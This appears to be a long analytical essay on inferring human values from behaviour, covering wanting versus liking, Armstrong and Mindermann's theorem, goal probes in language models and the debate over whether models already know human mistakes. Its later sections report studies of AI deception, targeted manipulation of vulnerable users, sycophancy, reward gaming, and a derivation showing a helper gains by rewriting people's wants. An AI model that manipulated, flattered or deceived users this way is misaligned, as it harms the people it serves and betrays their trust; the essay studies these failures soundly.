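Anyone looking for the dieter's reward function in her brain would probably start with dopamine, which many researchers in the 1980s thought produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, explain why they abandoned that view. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. When experimenters destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they still licked their lips as usual when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without making them show more pleasure in it.

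Robinson and Berridge call what dopamine produces "wanting" and the pleasure "liking", with quotation marks because neither has to be conscious. The two can also occur separately in people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. In a study by Fischman, cocaine users could press one button for salt water and another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said that both buttons were worthless, and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Their reports were wrong about what they had done, so they are a doubtful guide to why they did it.

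According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated drug use can make some people's dopamine systems more sensitive for years, so that the sight of the drug sets off stronger and stronger "wanting" even if the pleasure stays the same or declines. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* calls the extreme cases "irrational wants", in which the urge far exceeds the enjoyment the person expects.

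Suppose cake scores 8 on the dieter's "wanting" signal and 5 on her "liking" signal, while fruit scores 4 and 6. A helper that maximises the first signal brings her cake, and one that maximises the second brings her fruit. Neither signal necessarily reflects how much she cares about her diet, which may have little to do with how food tastes. "Liking" is the better candidate for her values, but it may be harder to find. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* attributes pleasure to a small, fragile network of "hedonic hotspots", and "wanting" to a large, robust dopamine system.

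Some researchers think "wanting" and "liking" are less separate than this. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats them as two aspects of the same reward system that are normally very closely related. If someone has an even chance of getting fruit juice worth 1 to her, her motivation beforehand is 0.5, and her pleasure when the juice arrives is 1. The numbers differ because she has learned the outcome in between. This account may well be right about ordinary choices. The rat experiments show that damage can separate "wanting" from "liking", but they don't show how often the two diverge in ordinary life.

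Even the clearest results depend on how the experimenters label a reaction. They call the rats' reaction "liking" because a parent would interpret a baby's face that way. I can't think of a good reason to doubt them, but the assumption came from our experience with babies, not from the rats' brains.

Armstrong's proposal to look for people's preferences in their mental models requires similar decisions. A critic of *Figuring out what Alice wants* pointed out that our brains also represent the preferences of other people when we think about them. If the dieter imagines how much her host will enjoy the cake, an observer would have to know that the enjoyment is the host's. The critic also doubted that neuroscientists could identify such models within ten years. Armstrong admitted that the techniques he had in mind were closer to science fiction for the moment, but the critic still considered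 this the most promising approach to learning values.

### What an AI system's behaviour leaves open

Access is much less of a problem with AI systems. Anyone who has a neural network's files can read every number in it, change any of them and run it again. But this white-box access comes without labels, since nobody wrote the network's variables by hand or named them.

Internal evidence can also help with prediction. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the complete policy, but real observers see an AI system in some situations and need to predict what it will do in others. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far behaviour allows this. They make the generous assumptions that the system maximises expected utility, that the observer knows what it is maximising, and that the system has correct beliefs about the effects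 of its actions in the environment where it is observed.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among the 40 per cent of patients with a certain level of blood pressure, B always works and A works half the time. The AI then moves to a clinic where another drug brings every patient to that level. One internal model that fits everything the observer has seen predicts that B will now work for 80 per cent of patients and A for 20 per cent. Another, which fits equally well, predicts that B will work for 40 per cent and A for 80 per cent, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

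Write $z$ for the level of blood pressure and $Y$ for the outcome, from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, where the treatment does not affect blood pressure and the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out A exactly when

$$P(z)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_B[Y \mid z] - \mathbb{E}_A[Y \mid z]\big) > 1 - P(z).$$

The left side is the share of patients who already had that blood pressure, multiplied by B's observed advantage. The right side is the share who did not. Nobody has seen how those other patients respond once the drug changes their blood pressure, so the AI might believe that A would cure them all and B none of them. Here the left side is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ and the right side is 0.6. If 80 per cent of patients had started at that blood pressure, the two sides would be 0.4 and 0.2, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A.

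Bellot and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, some internal model fits the observations and leads to the other choice. If the observer knows that something has changed but not how, no behaviour rules out any decision. Predictions also become less certain if the AI has learned to pursue something that only correlates with the outcome its trainers measured. In the original example, B's worst possible disadvantage is 0.4. It grows to 0.64 if a good measured outcome is at least 90 per cent likely to be good by the AI's own goal, and to 1, the maximum, if the observer assumes no connection between that goal and the measured outcome.

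New observations can fill these gaps, unlike the one between values and rationality. Someone able to read the AI's causal model could predict which treatment it would choose at the new clinic, and then check the prediction there.

### Reading a network's maps and plans

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for beliefs and plans inside GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, while it moved through grids towards a goal square. The model did worse on larger and more cluttered grids but equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected them. When a grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its moves off the best route were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one led past a useless key, it collected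 the key in 67 per cent of runs.

We could say that the model values keys a little, or that it wrongly expects the key to be useful, as keys usually are in puzzles. We face the same choice with the dieter. The researchers also trained *probes*, small programs that estimate something about the situation from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map, including the positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several moves long. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with them. An observer can therefore check whether a wrong move followed from a wrong map, which is progress in identifying mistakes.

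But probes have to be trained on correct answers. The researchers could provide these because they knew where the goal square was. There are no similar answers about whether the model wants the key.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied a language model writing code in several steps, such as checking a list for palindromes and then counting its long words. They defined a goal as a state that the system forms before acting, can carry out by different means, and keeps until it has finished. They found such states in 122 *attention heads*, the components that gather information from earlier text. They took the output of these heads before the model began a step and gave it to a second copy of the model, which described the coming step in English. The description matched about 60 per cent of the time at the end of the previous line, and over 90 per cent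 three tokens (words or parts of words) before the step began. These percentages are somewhat generous, because another language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones. Inserting the same output while the model worked on a program in another language usually made it carry out the same step there.

The evidence that these states guide the model's behaviour is good, but it is harder to say where the goal is. The model could still do most of the tasks when these 122 heads were the only ones in its upper layers that could read the instructions. It could also do most of them when the researchers blocked only those heads from reading the instructions, and its performance collapsed only when they blocked 250. Sen Sharma and colleagues argue that the model keeps rereading the instructions and comparing them with what it has written so far, so it does not seem to carry a goal along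 as it writes. When they changed what the heads read in the middle of a step, the model switched to a different step.

Sen Sharma and colleagues mostly found the next step of a task that someone else had set. A model that writes the palindrome check because it was asked to, and one that writes it to gain its users' trust for some other purpose, could both encode this step in the same way. They report that their method can also put a misaligned model's intentions into words, which would bear more directly on why the model acts. But some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that systems trained to imitate human writing have real intentions, and a definition that requires only the right kind of planning state will not persuade them.

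### If we could read the dieter's mind like code

Some disputes about the dieter would end quickly if neuroscientists could read her brain as easily as we read Alice's programs. If she ate the cake because she believed it was sugar-free, a scan would show the belief, and nearly everyone would agree that she had made a mistake. A scan could also show whether she had forgotten her diet or had thought about it and eaten the cake anyway.

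A brain scan could even show whether she represents the next day's unhappiness as −3 and halves it, or as −1.5 and counts it in full, which her behaviour at the party can't show. We would still have to decide whether the halving was a bias or a preference. The scan might also find neither number, only a habit of reaching for cake that grew stronger with every party. Then we would have to decide whether a habit can express what someone wants.

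## What if the observer can change the behaviour it learns from?

Armstrong's machine presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, then presses another. Suppose the outsider is a helper trying to give the machine what it wants. The machine will press 100 times before it shuts off, and the helper can flip the switch at any point or leave it alone. The table shows how many presses would give the machine what it wants.

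| What the machine wants | Never flip | Flip after 60 presses | Flip at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| To press the first button | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| To press the second button | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| To press whichever button it is pressing | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the first reading the helper should never touch the switch, on the second it should flip the switch at once, and on the third either choice is fine. The machine behaves the same way on all three. An observer with no access to the switch could leave the question open, but this helper has to either flip the switch or leave it alone, and leaving it alone is bad for a machine that wants the second button.

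When Armstrong reposted the example, one reader thought biology could settle the question. On this view, if flipping the switch made a living creature less likely to survive and reproduce, it damaged the creature, and the first reading is right. But a woman who decides not to have children greatly lowers her reproductive fitness, and few of us would conclude that something has damaged her.

### Changed wants or overridden ones

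People's behaviour can also be changed, by anything from advertising to brain surgery. A person's policy specifies what she would do in every situation, including after somebody has drugged her, lied to her or shown her a persuasive advertisement. An observer who knows the whole policy therefore learns nothing new when one of these things happens.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann add a label to every state, which is 0 if a program has not altered the person and 1 if it has. She perfectly pursues her original reward function $R$ when the label is 0, and another reward function $R^a$, which the program has chosen, when the label is 1.

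Suppose the dieter reliably declines cake until an app on her phone shows her advertisements that lead her to eat it at every party. One explanation is that her wants have changed and she pursues the new ones as rationally as she did the old. Another is that she still wants to keep to her diet and the app has overridden her planner. A third, odd explanation is that her wants have changed and the app has also overridden her planner, which by coincidence makes her do exactly what she now wants. All three fit everything she does. Her behaviour rules out only the possibility that neither her wants nor her planner changed, because then she would have gone on declining.

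Armstrong and Mindermann define a program as overriding a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour has high regret by that function. If each slice leaves the dieter worse off by 1 according to her original wants, then showing her the advertisements has a regret of 10 over ten parties, while leaving her alone has a regret of 0. This matches how most of us distinguish manipulative advertising, which leads her away from what she wants, from informative advertising, which helps her get it.

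But if her wants really did change, and each slice is now worth 1 to her, the same formula gives the advertisements a regret of 0 and leaving her alone a regret of 10. So we have to decide what she wants before we can use the definition to judge whether the app overrode her.

It also has no neutral starting point. If the app could make her perfectly rational and doesn't, that counts as overriding her too. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination are missing from their formalism.

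### How a helper could gain by manipulating

Suppose the program thinks that the altered wants are probably not really hers, and gives only a small probability $\varepsilon$ to the account on which they are. If it leaves her alone, she gets the most that her original wants allow, $V_R^{*}$, on either account. If it alters her, the expected total is

$$\varepsilon\, V^{*}_{R^a} + (1-\varepsilon)\, V^{\pi^a}_{R}.$$

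Here $V^{*}_{R^a}$ is how well she does by the altered wants, and $V^{\pi^a}_{R}$ is how well her altered behaviour serves her original ones.

For example, take a period of 100 days in which she can get at most 1 a day. Left alone, she would get a total of 10. The program could instead make her long to tap a green square on her phone every morning. That takes a few seconds and costs her almost nothing by her original wants, which still get 9.95. By the altered wants she gets 1 every day, or 100 in all. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, altering her scores

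$$0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 9.95 \approx 10.85,$$

which is more than 10. A program that maximises expected reward will therefore alter her, although it is 99 per cent sure that she doesn't care about green squares. At 99.9 per cent it would still do so, with a score of 10.04.

The program also chooses which desires to create, so it can search for ones that are easy to satisfy and barely disturb the rest of her life. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Pascal's wager, in which a large enough reward outweighs the low probability that God exists.

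If the person isn't fully rational, the program doesn't need the small probability. Suppose the dieter could score 10 on her own reward function but scores only 8, because she sometimes gives in to cake. The program can then pick that function as $R^a$ and turn her into someone who pursues it perfectly, which scores 10. Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot serving someone's preferences should not blindly obey her when she is irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the darker side of that argument, since such a robot would take control away from her.

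The derivation needs several assumptions, and dropping any of them would change the example. The program must give some probability to wants that it created itself. If it never counted them as hers, altering her would score 9.95 and it would leave her alone. The program must also be able to alter her completely and without penalty. Finally, she must not mind the manipulation itself, because $R$ ignores the label. If her dislike of being manipulated came to 1 in total, altering her would score 9.86.

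The least obvious assumption is that a point of reward means the same under both sets of wants. We can't learn this from her behaviour, since multiplying all her rewards by 10 would change nothing she does. If we rescaled each reward function so that the best possible total was 10, the altered wants would contribute only 0.1, and altering her would score 9.95. So a helper of this kind may gain by overriding people, and how much it gains depends on the probabilities and units its designers choose.

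### Which version of the person counts

Few real systems calculate anything like $\varepsilon$. Recommender systems usually learn from clicks, and a click reflects what someone wants when she clicks. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when a system scores each moment by what the person wants then, which in effect sets $\varepsilon$ to 1.

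In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores 100. The total is positive after the third, so any system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him.

Scoring everything by Bob's original wants avoids this but causes other problems. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his wants, it will keep him one, and if he loses interest on his own, it will try to win him back. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that acts on his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and to remain one, even though he is unhappy throughout.

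Making the system look only one step ahead doesn't reliably help either. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses people's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each one either allows influence that seems objectionable or forbids nearly everything. The most cautious rule lets the system act only when every version of the person that could come about would be at least as well off as if the system had done nothing. Bob's two versions disagree about conspiracy theories, so under this rule the system does nothing. These toy examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would.

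### What training on approval produces

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its makers had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

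In one set of conversations, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a first cigarette, and later rated the chatbot more highly if they went ahead. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This test is the closest to the green square, because the chatbot got higher ratings by changing what people did. In the other tests, it mostly told people what they already wanted to hear or deceived them about facts.

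The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy conversations respond well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everybody else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some cases, but the booking assistant switched from lying to talking people out of their trips.

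Language models played all the users, and the researchers designed the ones who could be exploited. The study therefore doesn't measure how many real people would reward such answers, but it shows that a minority as small as 2 per cent can be enough. The result also held for models of another family, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Real users seem to reward *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement or flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on 2,000 forum posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong and other members had voted that they were.

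They also had 800 Americans discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model, over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger in two experiments in which participants imagined a conflict. Telling these participants that a human had written the reply made no significant difference. Participants trusted the sycophantic models more and were keener to use them again.

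Everyone in the live experiment talked to a model, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from one model's flattery and how much from the other's criticism. Either way, one conversation changed what people said they would do about a real quarrel, and people preferred the model that left them surer of themselves. An observer who inferred their values from those preferences would conclude that they wanted agreement, and a program acting on that conclusion would agree with them more.

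*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of ordinary use, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, lead them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or have them act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, came up in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. This figure measures the potential for distortion, because the researchers could rarely see what people did afterwards.

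In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Yet some people regretted sending messages that the assistant had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". If we assume that regret signals a mistake, these people were wrong to send the messages, whatever rating they gave. But regret can only reveal influence that wore off or never fully worked, so it can't reveal the influence on Bob, who has no regrets once converted.

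### Telling persuasion from manipulation

Teachers, doctors and friends change what we want all the time, and we are often glad of it. A ban on influence would rule out theirs as well as that of manipulative apps.

We can sometimes tell manipulation from legitimate influence by checking facts. We don't need a theory of human values to see that the assistant deceived its user when it reported a successful booking. But a chatbot can manipulate without saying anything false, for example by listing only the pleasures of smoking. A person's values can also change without any false belief. If the dieter's friends persuade her that life is too short to refuse cake, they may not have got any facts wrong.

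We might compare what she wants now with what she would have wanted without the program, which is how Carroll and colleagues define influence. This comparison shows whether the program changed her, but not whether the change was bad, and other people's advertisements may have done much to shape what she would otherwise have wanted.

We could ask whether the person approves of the change. Asking her beforehand may rule out an education whose value she can't yet see, and asking her afterwards allows any manipulation that succeeds in winning her approval.

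Carroll and colleagues point out that if we change the story in one of their examples but keep the mathematics, we can change our minds about whether the influence is acceptable. Suppose Bob is a child, and the system gives him piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories. He hates the first lesson (−100) and loves the rest (100 each). Many parents would think it was kind to change him in this way. So we can't determine from the numbers whether the influence was acceptable, even if we know exactly what each version of Bob wants. We judge the two cases differently because we think music is worth loving and conspiracy theories are not worth believing. Our view of conspiracy theories is partly a matter of fact, but our view of music is a normative assumption.

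Sharma and colleagues openly make an assumption of this kind. They count as values only the deeper principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences. On that definition, the dieter's wish to keep to her diet is much more likely to count as a value than her wish for cake at a party, so an assistant that helped her get the cake might be acting against her values. Many people would accept this, but someone who thinks the dieter has let a principle spoil her evenings would say the assistant had done her a favour.

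Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has almost the same problem. She asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that and order her some. If the developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant may therefore have helped to make her want the food.

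## How much does the result matter for building AI that does what people want?

If Alice tells her assistant to refuse her a certain food and later asks for it, the assistant has to respond even though her behaviour doesn't settle which request it should honour. Researchers disagree about how serious this kind of problem is. Some think it blocks any attempt to build a machine that learns what people want and then pursues it better than they can. Others think that all learning needs assumptions, and that the ones needed here are easy to find.

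### The easy goal inference problem

In 2015, Christiano tried to isolate the difficulty by assuming away all the others. His *easy goal inference problem* is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given a table of what they would do after any sequence of observations and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. He thought this problem was wide open, and very hard even if the person lived in a toy world and made only simple decisions.

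Making predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve a model, can't help here because the table already predicts perfectly. Suppose a hospital wants a program to decide which patients with headaches need a brain scan. Its best doctor orders a scan for 40 patients in 100, and a program that follows a table of her decisions will do the same. She orders ten of those scans because she missed a tumour years ago. If the memory distorts her judgement, a better program would order only the other 30, but if it taught her how bad a missed tumour is, a better program would order all 40. The program can improve on the doctor only if it has a model of which decisions are errors, so Christiano wrote that the error model "isn't an afterthought – it's the main affair."

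He doubted that describing people's imperfections would be any easier than describing all of their behaviour. A principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would probably be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone wants a helper to pursue. He thought cognitive science might eventually provide a better answer, but would more likely show that the question was badly defined. He expected ordinary progress in AI to produce machines that predict people well and match experts, and he wanted to know what else we would need.

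Christiano reported that nobody knew how to solve the problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann later proved that it can't be solved from the table alone. Their theorem doesn't show that Christiano's problem is unsolvable, because he asked only for a *reasonable* answer, and a solution could use any common sense that we manage to write down.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Rohin Shah, who led the experiments on learning a planner from examples, distinguished two aims. Ambitious value learning, which he describes in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), tries to learn an explicit utility function from human behaviour, so that a more capable system could maximise it and make the world better than people could by themselves. Narrow value learning aims only at the behaviour that people want in a particular domain.

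Shah assumed that the ambitious version had unlimited computing power and data, and could even put someone in a simulated world with false memories to see what they do. He still thought it was difficult and probably the wrong aim. Wei Dai, a commenter, pointed out that even this much data might not reveal one set of values, because a person with a different past would want different things. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now, with their real memories. But what they come to value may still depend on which arguments they hear first, in which case there may be no single utility function to find. *Value Learning*, the series that includes Shah's essay, therefore next considers whether an AI system needs a utility function at all.

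Christiano agreed that simple error models had been good enough in narrow domains such as driving from A to B, where people are roughly rational and we already know most of what they want. He thought they probably wouldn't work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy. A city's residents may drive to work because they like driving, because the buses are bad or because they have never tried the train. The reason doesn't matter to a route planner, which only has to get them there by car, but it does matter when deciding whether to build a railway. The railway would also change the habits that the decision was based on.

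Many useful systems are closer to the route planner than to the city designer, and the theorem matters little for them. But a system can move from one kind of task to the other without anyone noticing. An assistant might start with the narrow task of booking restaurants, but if it also manages someone's calendar, money and messages, it is making decisions about how that person should live.

### The argument that common sense is enough

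One commenter accepted Armstrong's theorem but thought it was a weak objection to inverse reinforcement learning. He argued that we have plenty of natural assumptions to choose from, and that Armstrong had shown only that one of them, simplicity, was not enough. He compared concluding that the problem was very hard to trying 0 in an equation, finding that it didn't work, and deciding that the equation must be very hard to solve.

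Another commenter compared values to the files on a computer. A physicist could predict everything a computer does without mentioning files, and could claim that the disk contained any files at all by choosing a strange enough way of reading it. Nobody concludes from this that computers have no files. We define a file roughly as what appears when we open it in the file viewer. The commenter thought we could define values just as roughly, by assuming that people's actions serve their values better than most of the other things they could have done.

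This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem shows that people have no values. But programmers chose the file format, and we can open a file to check whether we have read it correctly. Nobody designed the dieter's values, and we have no similar test for them.

Armstrong asked the first commenter to write his assumptions down, and he did. His method would start with a list of things people did and things they could have done but didn't, and give each pair of planner and reward function a score with four parts:

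- how well the pair predicts what people do
- how much higher the reward function rates what they did than what they didn't
- a penalty for a complicated planner
- a penalty for a complicated reward function

He gave the first and last parts the most weight, because he cared more about getting the reward function right than the planner.

The second part contains the assumption that people mostly do what they want, and it counts heavily against the negated pair. But the method still has trouble with the other degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner, with a reward of zero everywhere, predicts perfectly and has the simplest possible reward function, so it is penalised only by the two parts with little weight. Adding more examples makes the second part count for more, since it is a sum over the examples, but it also favours the reward function that gives people a point for whatever they do.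 That function does as well as any other on both sums, and its penalty for complexity stops growing once it covers everything people do. Better weights might avoid both problems, but we can't work out from behaviour what they should be.

The method would also count every slice of cake the dieter eats as evidence that the dieter wants cake. Another reader raised a larger version of this worry. Suppose that, for reasons we don't yet understand, people's actions are making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A program built on the assumption that we are good at getting what we want would infer that we want that future. He found this interesting because people are already trying to build AI that might turn out to be dangerous. But he thought the worry was an objection to particular assumptions, and that the theorem added little to it.

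Armstrong later said that he and his critics were both right. When people judge each other, he thought, their instincts are a good guide and his critics have the better case. His result matters more for programming a powerful AI that could change the world in ways those instincts can't handle. He compared this with a program that learned chess from masters' games, which might not respond well if its opponent gave away a knight for nothing. A program that also had the rules of chess could work out that the move was a blunder, but nobody has written down the equivalent rules for human values.

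### Do language models already know what counts as a mistake?

Language models have changed this argument, because they learn from text that is full of people judging one another. Advice columns, novels and court records describe what people wanted, what they did instead and whether that was foolish. One reader of *A case for AI alignment being difficult* thought it obviously false that an AI would struggle to model human values, since language models already understand very well the values people express in words. We might therefore be able to ask a model for the assumptions instead of writing them ourselves.

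The theorem still applies here, since what people write is part of their behaviour, and a perfect language model would be much like Christiano's table. But a language model makes the missing assumption much easier to state. Instead of writing a theory of human bias, we can ask the model "Which of her actions were mistakes?", which is 35 characters long, and it supplies the details about anchoring, temptation and politeness.

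We still can't use simplicity to choose that question. "None of her actions were mistakes." is one character shorter, and if each character takes eight bits, the simplicity prior favours it by 256 to 1. A person has to choose the question, though almost anyone could do it in a few seconds. Armstrong's whole research agenda was meant to serve the same purpose.

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) started a long argument about whether this should make us more optimistic. Barnett was writing about researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had warned for years that human values are hard to specify. In Yudkowsky's best-known example, you ask a genie to get your mother out of a burning building, and it throws her out. You wanted her alive and unhurt, but you wished only for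 her to be further from the building. Soares wrote in 2016 that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task."

Barnett replied that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year, already did this fairly well. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. He expected that we would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good or bad, and use its answers as a value function about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. He argued that MIRI had described two hard problems, writing down what people value and getting a machine to pursue it, and that the first now looked easier than MIRI had thought. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected AI never to understand them.

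Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a highly intelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people would approve of, and that the hard part was getting it to want those things. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help if we could build the machine but are no reason to think we can. Other readers asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own, which is the same problem as the dieter's, applied to a machine.

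Soares made a different objection, which bears more directly on the theorem. He argued that answering ethical questions as well as a person does is not enough if a powerful system searches for whatever scores best by those answers. Suppose a judge overrates one plan in every thousand. Someone choosing between five plans will rarely encounter an overrated one, but a system that considers a million will find about a thousand, and the highest-scoring plan is quite likely to be one of them. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better judgement than a human's, and said that MIRI's earlier writing hadn't asked for it. Soares replied that people couldn't directly name what is worth pursuing to that extent either. He thought careful people might manage it indirectly, by describing a process of reflection for the machine to follow, but he expected much worse results if the machine consulted a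 language model's representation of people instead of the people themselves.

They were partly using "human values" in different senses. If the term means what people would say when asked, language models already know a great deal about human values. If it means what people would conclude after long and careful thought, it is unclear whether anyone knows what those values are, and a model trained on what people have written so far has no special access to them. The theorem matters less under the first meaning, because we have already agreed to trust what people say. A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording but kept his main claim that current models don't take instructions so literally that the results are disastrous, as many people had feared. This modest claim seems right as a description of ordinary use.

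### What later evidence adds

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes explains why today's models behave well and why later ones might not. He argues that language models do most of what they do because a person would write something similar in the same situation. Training on text turns observations of people directly into behaviour, so the model picks up people's good manners too. He contrasts this with a person without social instincts who sees a man queuing for ice cream. That person learns what the man wants and how to get ice cream, but doesn't come to care whether the man gets any. Byrnes expects future systems to learn mainly from rewards and to treat what people want as another fact about their surroundings.

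He gives made-up but plausible figures for how much imitation contributes. The chance that a model produces the answer to a hard mathematical problem might be $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1 per cent after training on text, 1 per cent after training on human ratings, and 30 per cent after training on problems with checkable answers. In bits, training on text supplies

$$\log_2 \frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}} \approx 156$$

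out of a total of about 164, or 95 per cent. That is less than the 99 per cent he suggests, but it still makes imitation by far the largest part. As the other kinds of training grow, its share should fall. He cites reports from heavy users that newer models trained to reason lie and cheat more than the ones before them.

Those reports are weak evidence, and he mentions that they could also be explained by bugs in early versions of this training that rewarded cheating. The systems he is most worried about don't exist yet. But if current models act on human judgements about mistakes because of imitation, their success is weaker evidence about systems that depend less on imitation.

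Work on flattery suggests that training on people's ratings has already pulled some models' answers away from people's judgements. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the models often sided with forum posters whom other members had judged to be in the wrong. Anyone who used those replies as a guide to human mistakes would have been misled. The models may still have been able to predict the forum's judgement, and might have answered differently if a third party had asked. So before we rely on a model to identify human mistakes, we have to choose whose point of view it should take and make sure that training hasn't led it to flatter whoever is asking.

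### Doing without the decomposition

Developers can build a useful assistant without dividing behaviour into values and mistakes, most simply by having it imitate people. An assistant can save the dieter time by ordering what she would have ordered, even if it can't tell whether the cake is a lapse and never improves on her choices. But its developers still have to decide whom it should copy, and when. A hospital that trains its program on its best doctor has already judged the other doctors' decisions to be worse. Chatbot developers make many such judgements. Chatbots learn from internet text, which contains rude and incoherent writing as well as helpful advice. By rewarding only some of the behaviour that results, developers decide which parts of human conduct count as errors.

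Companies can also write down how they want a system to behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. A written rule can settle a case that behaviour leaves open, such as whether an assistant should respect a user's considered plans over her passing requests. But the company has then decided that considered plans are the better guide to what she wants, which was the disputed question. The model must also work out which of her requests is the considered one. Language models usually do this sensibly because they interpret the rule as a person would, whereas a reward written in computer code is applied exactly as written. Byrnes mentions a program trained to play Tetris that paused the game forever so that it would never lose, and he expects more behaviour like this if future systems learn mainly from coded rewards.

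Shah argued that even asking people what they want relies on an error model. Wei Dai had suggested that an AI could first find out how someone would like to live while they worked out their values, perhaps in a safe place with good company and help with philosophy. It could then learn the rest from the lives they preferred. Shah replied that this assumes everything people do might be a mistake except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this was better than most error models, and might work. Dai doubted even that, because he thought he was almost certainly mistaken about how he wanted his life to go. For example, he wanted freedom from manipulation only because he didn't know how to let an AI change his mind safely. Shah accepted this, but pointed out that an AI with a slightly wrong picture of someone's values might still produce a very good future.

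A cautious system could ask only when it is unsure, for instance when several plausible accounts of someone's values conflict. It would ask about the dieter's cake, since the two readings of it lead to different recommendations. It wouldn't detect a mistake that all the accounts share.

### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI, because people construct them from reasons and values and sometimes can't form one. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she may be very poor and a rich country without political freedom may neither prefer one nor be indifferent. A reward function would still have to score one higher or both the same. They therefore propose limiting reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against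 one another.

Elsewhere, they want AI systems to follow standards that suit their roles, so a general assistant should act as a good assistant would. They want the people affected to negotiate and agree on these standards.

Suppose people agree that when a user's request conflicts with an earlier instruction, a good assistant should remind her of it once and then do as she asks. The assistant can then handle the dieter's order without deciding whether she wants the cake more than the diet. People who disagree about dieting might still accept the rule, just as people with different religions can accept the same rules about noise. If she is allergic to nuts and orders a cake that contains them, the assistant should assume she made a mistake, and hardly anyone would object.

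However, people who agreed on this rule would need some view of how often an earlier instruction is wiser than a later one. If they thought lapses were common and harmful, they might tell the assistant to refuse. The assumption about error would then be part of the norm instead of part of a theory about the dieter. This is an improvement, because people can see the norm, argue about it and change it. They may still disagree in hard cases, such as whether an assistant should help someone leave her family for a new religious group.

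A system that tried to learn norms from behaviour would face a similar problem. If most drivers do 80 where the sign says 70, their behaviour alone doesn't show whether they are breaking a norm or following a different one.

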